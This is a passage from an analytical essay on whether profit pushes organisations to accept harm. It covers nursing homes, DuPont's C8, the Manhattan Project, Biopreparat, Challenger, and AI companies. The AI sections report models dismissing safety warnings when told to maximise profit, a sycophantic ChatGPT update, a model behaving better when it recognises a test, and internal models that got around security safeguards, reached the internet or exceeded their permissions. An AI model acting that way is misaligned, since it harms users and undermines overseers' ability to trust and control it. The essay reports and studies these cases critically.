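Not all of this is moral decay, because someone who cares only about how many mice survive has little reason to refuse when the others will probably kill them anyway. But the group still kills almost all of its mice, and each member can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. This is the problem of many hands, expressed in probabilities. No market is involved, so a government laboratory that gave eight officials the same choice would face the same problem.

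### Small stakes and student samples

The students in Zurich who gave up a 60-franc donation for 10 francs valued a franc for the patient at less than a sixth of a franc for themselves, if we ignore the money for their partner. One sixth is also the threshold for the founder in the invented case, who releases the model if *k* is below it. This does not show that 41% of founders would release the model.

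A person's *k* may change with the size of the stakes. Someone who takes 10 francs without much thought may agonize over a decision that could kill thousands. But a student can afford to lose 10 francs, while a founder who delays a launch may lose the company. Larger stakes increase both the temptation to accept harm and the reasons to resist it, and these experiments can't show which increases faster.

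The harm was also more certain in the Bonn experiment. Participants had just watched a mouse die and knew what would happen if they took the money. An AI developer usually faces a disputed chance of a harm that nobody has seen, which makes it much easier to believe what is convenient. None of the experiments with mice or donations tests the effect of this uncertainty.

Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of an incentive from the kind of person who seeks it out. But selective hiring and quitting shape a company's staff, so employees may behave differently from students assigned at random. The participants were also strangers who spent about an hour together, with no colleagues to disappoint, no law to break and no reputation to protect. Some of these missing pressures would make people more careful and some less, so it isn't clear whether the experiments overestimate or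 underestimate the harm employees would accept.

These studies are better at showing that a mechanism exists than at showing how strong it is inside a company. Estimating its strength requires evidence from real firms.

### Language models told to pursue profit

Companies now use AI models for some of the work that Armstrong's participants role-played, such as deciding which warnings the board should see. Eric So, who studies accounting and business at MIT, tested what happens when a company tells such a model to maximise profit.

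*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on reviewing documents for an invented maker of cleaning products. Each document paired an ambiguous warning with a reassuring explanation from a company expert. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for telling the board. Each model reviewed the documents with and without an extra paragraph that named profitability as the model's primary objective and warned against both false alarms and missed risks.

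Across 3,600 runs, the profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the warning by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. These runs included a third version that spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but with the instruction they more often used profit as a reason to dismiss it and less often as a reason to investigate. With the instruction, they also rated the same facts as less serious.

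This tests the effect of instructions. It isn't evidence about human greed, because the models don't own shares or need a salary. The closest parallel is Armstrong's boardroom experiment, where a stated duty changed participants' decisions even though they earned nothing from them.

Other objectives had effects similar to that of profit. In a second test with four of the models, So removed the warning about false alarms and varied the objective. "Maximize profitability" raised dismissals by 8.3 points, while efficiency and growth each raised them by 9.7, and "sound business judgment" by 7.2. A charity that told its model to be efficient might have the same problem. Telling the models to serve all stakeholders raised dismissals by 6.4 points, a borderline result, whereas Armstrong's findings on boards would suggest a decrease.

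An instruction to put safety first made almost no difference (0.6 points). The models responded to profit but not to safety, which So takes as a sign that they weren't simply following orders. A simpler possibility is that they already treated safety as the priority when nobody gave them an objective. The safety instruction would then have added nothing new, while the other instructions gave them something else to care about as well.

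The instruction raised dismissals by more than 15 points in OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but hardly at all in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. Every model raised the alarm when the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard. In a small follow-up, making o4-mini reason for longer cut the effect from about 20 points to 3. These are older models, so the exact figures may not apply to the ones companies use now. Still, the differences between models suggest that a developer's training can make a model much less sensitive to how a company words its goals.

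## Have other dangerous industries done more harm for profit than without it?

Other industries, some run for profit and some for a government, have faced dangerous decisions with far more at stake than a student's ten francs. None of these cases is a controlled experiment, and all differ from AI in important ways. But court files, medical records and official inquiries sometimes show what the staff knew, what their managers wanted and who gained. Outsiders can rarely see this at an AI company.

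### Nursing homes under new owners

A private equity firm buying a nursing home comes closest to the incentive swap. The home still does the same work, but its new owner has stronger reasons to raise profits quickly. Private equity firms buy companies mostly with borrowed money, which the purchased company has to repay, and usually sell them within three to seven years. The fund's managers typically keep 20% of the profit.

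Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. They compared each home before and after its sale, and used other for-profit homes to account for changes over time. Their records covered 4.2 million patients on short stays under Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. In this initial comparison, patients' chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by only about 2% after a sale.

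But the homes also took in healthier patients after a sale, which hid some of the damage. To reduce this problem, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how close they lived to a home owned by private equity. Most people choose a home near where they live (half of these patients went less than five miles), so if two similar patients live in different parts of a city, the one closer to such a home is more likely to go there, for reasons unrelated to her health. The comparison therefore removes most of the effect of homes picking patients, or of patients picking homes. It assumes that living near such a home affects survival only by making people more likely to go there. Nobody can prove that, but patients who lived nearer and farther away were very similar in age, sex and previous illness.

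On this estimate, going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by about two percentage points, or 11%. That implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. (An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the figures at 10% and 20,150.)

Staffing probably explains part of the increase in deaths. The assistants and practical nurses who do most of the daily care worked about 3% fewer hours per patient, while the hours of more qualified registered nurses rose by about 10%. Earlier research suggests the cut in daily care would account for only about an eighth of the extra deaths. Deaths rose by 14% among healthier patients and 8% among sicker ones, and this may be because healthier patients depend more on staff having time to help them to the toilet or keep them clean enough to avoid an infection.

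The homes' reported profits didn't rise, but the new owners could make money in other ways. Interest payments more than tripled, and the homes paid more in rent and management fees. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare for $6.3 billion in 2007 and sold its buildings for $6.1 billion four years later. The chain then had to pay rent on the buildings it had owned, and it went into bankruptcy in 2018.

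The study contains no evidence about what the owners or nurses intended. The 22,500 deaths average one or two a year in each home, among patients who had about a one-in-six chance of dying anyway. A manager could easily miss that, and the government's quality ratings for short stays didn't count deaths. So the owners could have cut costs in good conscience, without ever deciding that money was worth more than lives or learning that more patients had died.

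The study also left out charitable homes, so it compares a stronger profit motive with a weaker one. Private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and the effect might differ in homes they passed over. Gupta and colleagues cite other research that found private equity owners increased staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they didn't. Like the patients, buyers of AI can't easily judge the safety of what they are getting. But unlike AI companies, the average nursing home gets three quarters of its revenue from the government, at fixed rates that don't depend on quality.

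### When accidents cost the owner money

Private equity has had the opposite effect on some workers. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examines buyouts of publicly traded American companies. Injury rates at their workplaces fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies weren't simply reporting fewer injuries. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely, and some said they had set out to reduce injuries.

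A likely reason for the difference is that some harms cost owners more money than others. An injury to a worker stops production, may lead to a fine, and makes it harder to hire others without paying them more. A patient's death two months after leaving a nursing home costs its owner almost nothing. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it fits the argument about externalities, that owners who want profit will reduce the harms they have to pay for and neglect the rest.

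Even when a harm is costly to the company, managers may fail to prevent it because they are short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries rose by about 5.6% in the year after a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation. Because bad managers might both borrow too much and run dangerous factories, Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash companies had: a temporary tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. The results implied that a company whose cash flow rose by one standard deviation would have roughly 8% to 12% fewer injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw can't rule out that other differences between the companies explain these results, but those differences would have had to look like the effect of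 cash in three unrelated events.

Among these companies, an injury rate one standard deviation higher went with a company value about 6% lower, so injuries weren't making them rich. Safety spending pays off slowly, and a company that needs money this year may postpone it even when spending now would leave shareholders better off in the long run.

Wanting more money and needing to stay solvent can lead a company to different decisions. A very profitable company can wait six weeks, while one that must impress investors next month may not be able to. That is why a patient funder changed the founder's decision in the invented case. A policy that made AI less profitable but left companies just as desperate for funding could therefore make them less careful.

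### DuPont and C8

The chemical company DuPont began using C8, also known as PFOA, in 1951 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the end of the 1970s, its scientists knew that C8 was toxic and built up in the human body. In 1981, two of seven babies born to workers who had handled it had eye and nostril defects, and DuPont moved women out of the unit. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from homes and shops near the plant and found C8 in it.

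In May 1984, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide what to do about C8. They knew the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using it, but they worried about losing a very profitable business. They could also have kept using it and burned the waste in an incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They did neither, and DuPont later more than doubled its production. This is a clear example of the override claim, because executives overruled the company's own specialists to protect revenue.

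Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out what this decision was worth to shareholders. They converted future sums into 1984 values, since a payment decades away costs less than the same payment today. Safe government debt then paid 9.8% a year, so about $31 million set aside in 1984 would have grown into the $670 million that DuPont agreed to pay 3,500 people in 2017. These are their main figures:

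| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using C8 | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $19 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby | $369 million |
| Legal payments DuPont made up to 2017 | $100 million |

For society as a whole, spending $19 million to prevent $369 million in harm would have been an obvious bargain. (The harm was probably larger, because the estimate covers only six diseases and leaves out the environment.) But a company that cared only about its shareholders would have skipped the incinerator when

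*B* > *π*(*L* + *R*)

where *B* is the money saved, *π* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the legal cost and *R* is the cost of a damaged reputation. Leaving out reputation, this becomes 19 > 100*π*, so polluting paid as long as the chance of getting caught was below 19%. If a damaged reputation had cost another $100 million, the threshold would have been 9.5%.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers would have put the chance of being caught below 19%, because it took several unlikely events to catch the company. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies agreed to represent a farming family whose cattle had died. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails without realising that the company's servers kept them. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each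 for a blood test and an interview, for a study of about 65,000 people. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This argument is suggestive, but almost any series of events looks unlikely once you list each step, and DuPont might have been caught another way. Nobody has found a document in which executives estimated the chance of getting caught.

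The same figures can show how little concern for outsiders it would have taken to change the decision. Suppose an executive put the chance of getting caught at 10%, so that the expected legal cost was $10 million. With *k* again as the weight on a dollar of harm to others, and ignoring any compensation the victims received, the executive skips the incinerator when

19 > 10 + 369*k*

which is to say when *k* is below about 0.024. Anyone who counted a neighbour's dollar as worth three cents would have built it. So either the people at the meeting cared remarkably little about the neighbours, or they didn't believe the harm would be anything like this large.

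The memo from the meeting gives some support to the second possibility. It recorded a consensus that C8 wasn't dangerous at low levels over a long period, though it left out important facts. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents don't clearly show executives consciously deciding to hurt people, but the documents do show them avoiding information. When company scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." The profit motive may have influenced executives largely by giving them a reason not to find out.

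AI companies, like DuPont, know more about their products than any regulator does. American law relied on chemical companies to report substantial risks themselves, and most apparently didn't. When the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. But a cyberattack by an AI system can become public within days, so decades of delay wouldn't protect the system's developer in the same way. Slower harms, such as people becoming dependent on chatbots, look more like those from C8. DuPont also had a cheap precaution available, a $19 million incinerator, whereas no comparable precaution is available against loss of control of an AI system.

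### The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

DuPont has also run a dangerous plant for almost no profit. During the Second World War, it built and operated a plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington State, for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. It received its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The plant released radioactive iodine over nearby farms, most heavily in 1945, and the people living there learned the scale of the releases only in 1986. Wartime secrecy makes this a poor comparison with Teflon, but giving up profit didn't make the plant safe for its neighbours.

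Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they were afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes the "disagreeable shock" he felt in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Rotblat left before Christmas. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, the American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons.

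Hardly anyone followed Joseph Rotblat in leaving the atomic bomb project. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

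Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined to beat Germany to the bomb. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, they were close to success and the government had other uses for the weapon. The project tested its first bomb ten weeks later. Many AI researchers likewise say they are building AI only so that someone worse doesn't get there first. The Manhattan Project suggests that the work might continue even if that rival dropped out.

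Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the bomb was used. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to take up the idea of a bomb in 1939, wrote a petition that he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed on 17 July 1945. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. In an earlier draft dated 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), the scientists explained their change of position, writing that "until recently" they had had to reckon with an atomic attack on the United States.

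The signatories were a minority of the laboratory, but many of their colleagues also had doubts. In a poll of 150 scientists there that month, 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the bomb. The rest preferred a demonstration in America or no use at all.

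The scientists' objections had little effect. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, had already refused to pass an earlier memorandum from Szilard to Truman, and Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. It hadn't reached the president when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. The scientists had no more residual control than employees of an AI company, and they had fewer ways to protest or leave, because secrecy law stopped them from telling the public. But they could object to their employer's purpose, which was to build a weapon. AI companies mostly say they are building something useful, so their staff have to object to a risk, which is harder to agree on.

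### Biopreparat

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme to make them, partly through a new organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. At its height, Biopreparat employed around 30,000 people.

Scientists helped to start Soviet research on genetically engineered weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, urged the country's leaders to pursue it, both to strengthen the military and to get money for Soviet molecular biology, which had fallen far behind during the decades when the state rejected modern genetics. The government agreed, and the weapons research also gave biologists laboratories.

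Ken Alibek, a doctor who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, described the work in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He knew he was making weapons, and he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. In December 1991, he visited the American sites and found that their weapons programme had ended long before. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States. Many lower-ranking staff knew only their own part of the work and a cover story about its peaceful purpose.

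Biopreparat's staff could earn higher pay, better housing and promotion, so money still influenced them even though the organization had no shareholders. The same could be true of a government AI project, since its researchers would still have careers to protect without a profit motive.

In April 1979, an army plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, part of the same national programme, accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, and the government blamed contaminated meat. It then moved production to a new Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan, where Alibek later developed a more potent anthrax weapon. In Shapira and Zingales' formula, *π* was close to zero. DuPont's neighbours waited many years for the truth, but a farmer could eventually hire a lawyer, and a court could order the company to hand over its documents. The families in Sverdlovsk had no such option, and the Russian government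 admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The false belief about a rival is the part of this story that most resembles AI. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory from outside, and outsiders similarly struggle to tell what an AI company is training its models to do. The weapons are a weaker parallel, because Biopreparat aimed to cause mass death and no frontier AI company has that aim.

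### Challenger and the slow acceptance of risk

NASA, the American space agency, wanted its astronauts to come home alive. On the unusually cold morning of 28 January 1986, it launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets.

Engineers had known for years that the O-rings could be damaged. The design allowed for no damage, but hot gas eroded one of the rings on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger. They then studied it, found that the ring had still sealed the joint and had a second ring behind it, and formally accepted the risk. Each safe return after that seemed to confirm their analysis. When a later flight caused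 worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

Suppose reviewers always accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst so far. After ten reviews, the limit can reach 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times where it began. Nobody would have approved a sixfold increase at the start, but the reviewers never had to approve more than a 20% increase at once.

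A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because they worried that the rubber rings wouldn't seal quickly enough in the cold. But rings had been damaged on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one, so the engineers' data looked inconclusive, and NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers talked it over privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

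Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. Those rules gave more weight to numbers than to an engineer's sense that something was wrong. Money and deadlines also mattered in her account, but earlier and less directly. NASA had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights, and over the years its staff came to see working under that pressure as normal. Warnings also got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy, so the most senior managers never heard about the argument that evening.

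There was some profit motive, because Thiokol was a business and NASA was a major customer. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds to accommodate NASA. Vaughan gives this less weight. Thiokol would have lost far more from a disaster than from a day's delay, and its managers seem to have believed that the launch was safe enough.

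In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts after foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Most of the people making decisions had changed since the Challenger disaster in 1986, so Columbia is a rough test of whether replacing the people changes the outcome, and the result was much the same. The investigators blamed NASA's culture and organisation as much as the foam.

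The shuttle case is the closest to AI of those without a profit-seeking owner. An AI company releases one model after another, and each tends to show some odd behaviour in testing that nobody fully understands. When the junior researcher in the invented case finds a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test, her colleagues may be alarmed. If the release goes well, the next such model will worry them less, and after ten releases the behaviour may be an item on a list of known issues. This can happen without anyone becoming greedier. The AI case is worse in one important way, because engineers could recover the shuttle's boosters and measure the damage, whereas a model that behaved safely may leave no trace of how close it came to doing something else.

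### The same machinery under different owners

The historical cases above were all chosen because something went badly wrong. They show that people can build dangerous technology or hide its risks without a profit motive, but they can't show whether public or private organisations do so more often. Comparing many ordinary plants that do the same job is a better way to find out.

In 2016, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared government-owned and private facilities in the United States that were covered by clean air and drinking water laws, including power plants and water utilities. The government-owned facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. A regulator can threaten a company's profits, but a fine on a city's water utility falls on the city's residents, and the city can appeal to politicians for help.

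Around half of America's commercial nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market, which gave their owners a stronger profit motive. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety didn't get worse after these sales and improved by some measures. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for a safety problem, so the new owners had a financial reason to prevent such problems.

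Together with the nursing home findings, these results suggest that the effect of profit depends heavily on whether the owner pays for the harm. Stronger incentives went with more deaths in nursing homes, where patients died after leaving and nobody counted the deaths, but not where a fault stopped production. AI companies have both kinds of risk. If a model deletes a paying customer's files, its developer loses business, so profit gives the company a reason to fix it. The risk that a model helps a stranger attack a third party, or one day escapes control, is much closer to that of C8 in the tap water, because the company might not pay for most of the harm.

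Government ownership wouldn't automatically solve that problem. The Soviet state ignored harms to its own citizens, and no court could make it pay. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. NASA answered to Congress and the press, and it still lost two shuttle crews. But public inquiries published what had gone wrong, so engineers elsewhere learned about the O-ring failure that destroyed Challenger and the foam strike that doomed Columbia.

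## What have AI companies done when revenue and caution conflicted?

If owners mainly prevent the harms they have to pay for, AI companies should be most cautious about those harms. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made some decisions that favoured revenue or their competitive position and others that favoured caution. Enough is public about several of these decisions to compare them with that prediction.

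### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing between new versions of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It tested a handful of them on some users, and a version that staff called HH did best. Four of the more than 40 current and former employees whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

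OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Three days after the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had launched the update because the people who tried it had liked it, and admitted that this was "the wrong call".

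The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, though some had found the model slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account says who made the final decision.

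Nobody has published an estimate of what HH was worth to OpenAI, but the company needed billions of dollars from investors, and the share of users who came back had become an important internal measure. Still, the release can be explained without greed. OpenAI's executives had figures showing that users liked HH and only a few colleagues' opinions against it, and they neglected the concerns they couldn't measure, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

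Tests like OpenAI's are also bad at detecting rare harms. When the company later analysed a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. In an invented test on 50,000 users, that is 35 people. If a new version doubled the number, the other 35 would barely affect the average, and the version could still win easily. (The 0.07% includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.)

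OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing HH, since users disliked it and the previous version was ready. Its choice of replacement is more revealing, because it went back to a March version that Altman had also called too sycophantic. Returning to an even earlier one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including three who died. They couldn't show how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

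OpenAI released a safer model, GPT-5, in August 2025. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is better evidence of commercial pressure than the release of HH, because by then OpenAI knew what could go wrong when it tuned a chatbot to please users. But a growth target isn't harmful in itself, and the company had also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for the parents of children who talked about suicide.

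### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

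Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly. And one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest protections, since a RAND study had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

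Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet. The founder in the invented case who fears a careless rival reasons the same way.

The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost. It could have meant that it feared what a careless rival would build, or that it feared losing customers to one. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers that explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

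Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. They involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could squeeze two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are as good |
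| A competitor is close and careless | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes the race that people worry about. A company that cared only about money would refuse to promise a delay there, because that is where a delay would lose it the most money. A company that sincerely thought a pause would help only careless developers would also refuse. The top row is harder to reconcile with pure profit-seeking because it commits Anthropic to giving up some of any lead it has, although Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead.

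There is no public estimate of what a pause would have cost Anthropic, but a lot of growth was at risk. The company's sales rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its implementation, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps govern the company. It isn't publicly known whether any of these people argued for keeping the promise. Mowshowitz says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a commitment.

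The new version may at least make the company's reasoning easier to check. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it judges the danger from AI to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain how that comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report.

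### OpenAI holds back its models

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

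OpenAI then halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

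In April 2025, OpenAI gave user figures more weight than its testers' concerns, but in September 2026 its researchers prevailed. The company may have learned from HH, the April 2025 update, after which it promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the figures looked good. The researchers may also have had stronger evidence than the testers, who felt that something was off. Or OpenAI may have had more to lose, since another attack after the one involving Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and strict regulation, and frightened away customers. OpenAI has acknowledged that slowing down puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but it hasn't quantified this. Giving up the upgrade still left it able to sell its main product, the original Astra.

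David Robinson, who quit OpenAI over its culture, criticised its reliance on what it calls iterative deployment, which he described as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The Indian Express quotes a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The training pauses fit both descriptions, because OpenAI did stop training, but after failures. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI's side, because the company held it back because of its own tests, before the public could use it.

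### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026, the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it.

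The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026. The Pentagon's label was a bigger threat, because it could also make military contractors stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 28 August a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation for constitutionally protected speech, and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. A second case was still pending before an appeals court in Washington in mid-September. The dispute apparently continued after the ruling, since CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* still described Anthropic as barred in late October, when the company listed the conflict among the risks to investors.

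Anthropic's other business far outweighed whatever it lost. By the time of its filing, nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Most of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and do office work. They would probably have bought it anyway, though some customers may have admired the refusal.

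Anthropic's refusal seems inconsistent with its reason for dropping the promise to pause, which it did at around the same time and under the same chief executive. If it is pointless to stop when a less careful company will carry on, it may also be pointless to refuse a military contract that a less careful company could take. Amodei might reply that a company should refuse to do some things even if others will do them, but that training a powerful model isn't one of them. A simpler explanation is that refusing the Pentagon endangered a small part of Anthropic's revenue, while a long pause would have endangered nearly all of it.

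### Six weeks without a training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve security and to make the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough.

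Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model.

Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic announced a training delay, but they can't confirm that it happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training start. The best supporting evidence is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Lying to investors would be legally risky, so even the sceptical Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the company kept releasing products, including two new models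 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take twelve months would take six, or seven and a half with the delay. Anthropic was also continuing smaller-scale research during the delay.

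Companies must also keep paying for computing capacity during a delay. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $355–380 billion on capacity from SpaceX, Amazon and Google, and must make many of those payments regardless of how much it uses. It may recover part of the cost by using the computers to serve paying customers.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because they already knew about the delay from the prospectus. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), on a German investment site, lists other possible causes, including rumours of strong November sales and the addition of the shares to indexes that many funds have to follow. By 3 December, the price had reached a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster,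 but it isn't clear that they liked it.

### How caution can pay

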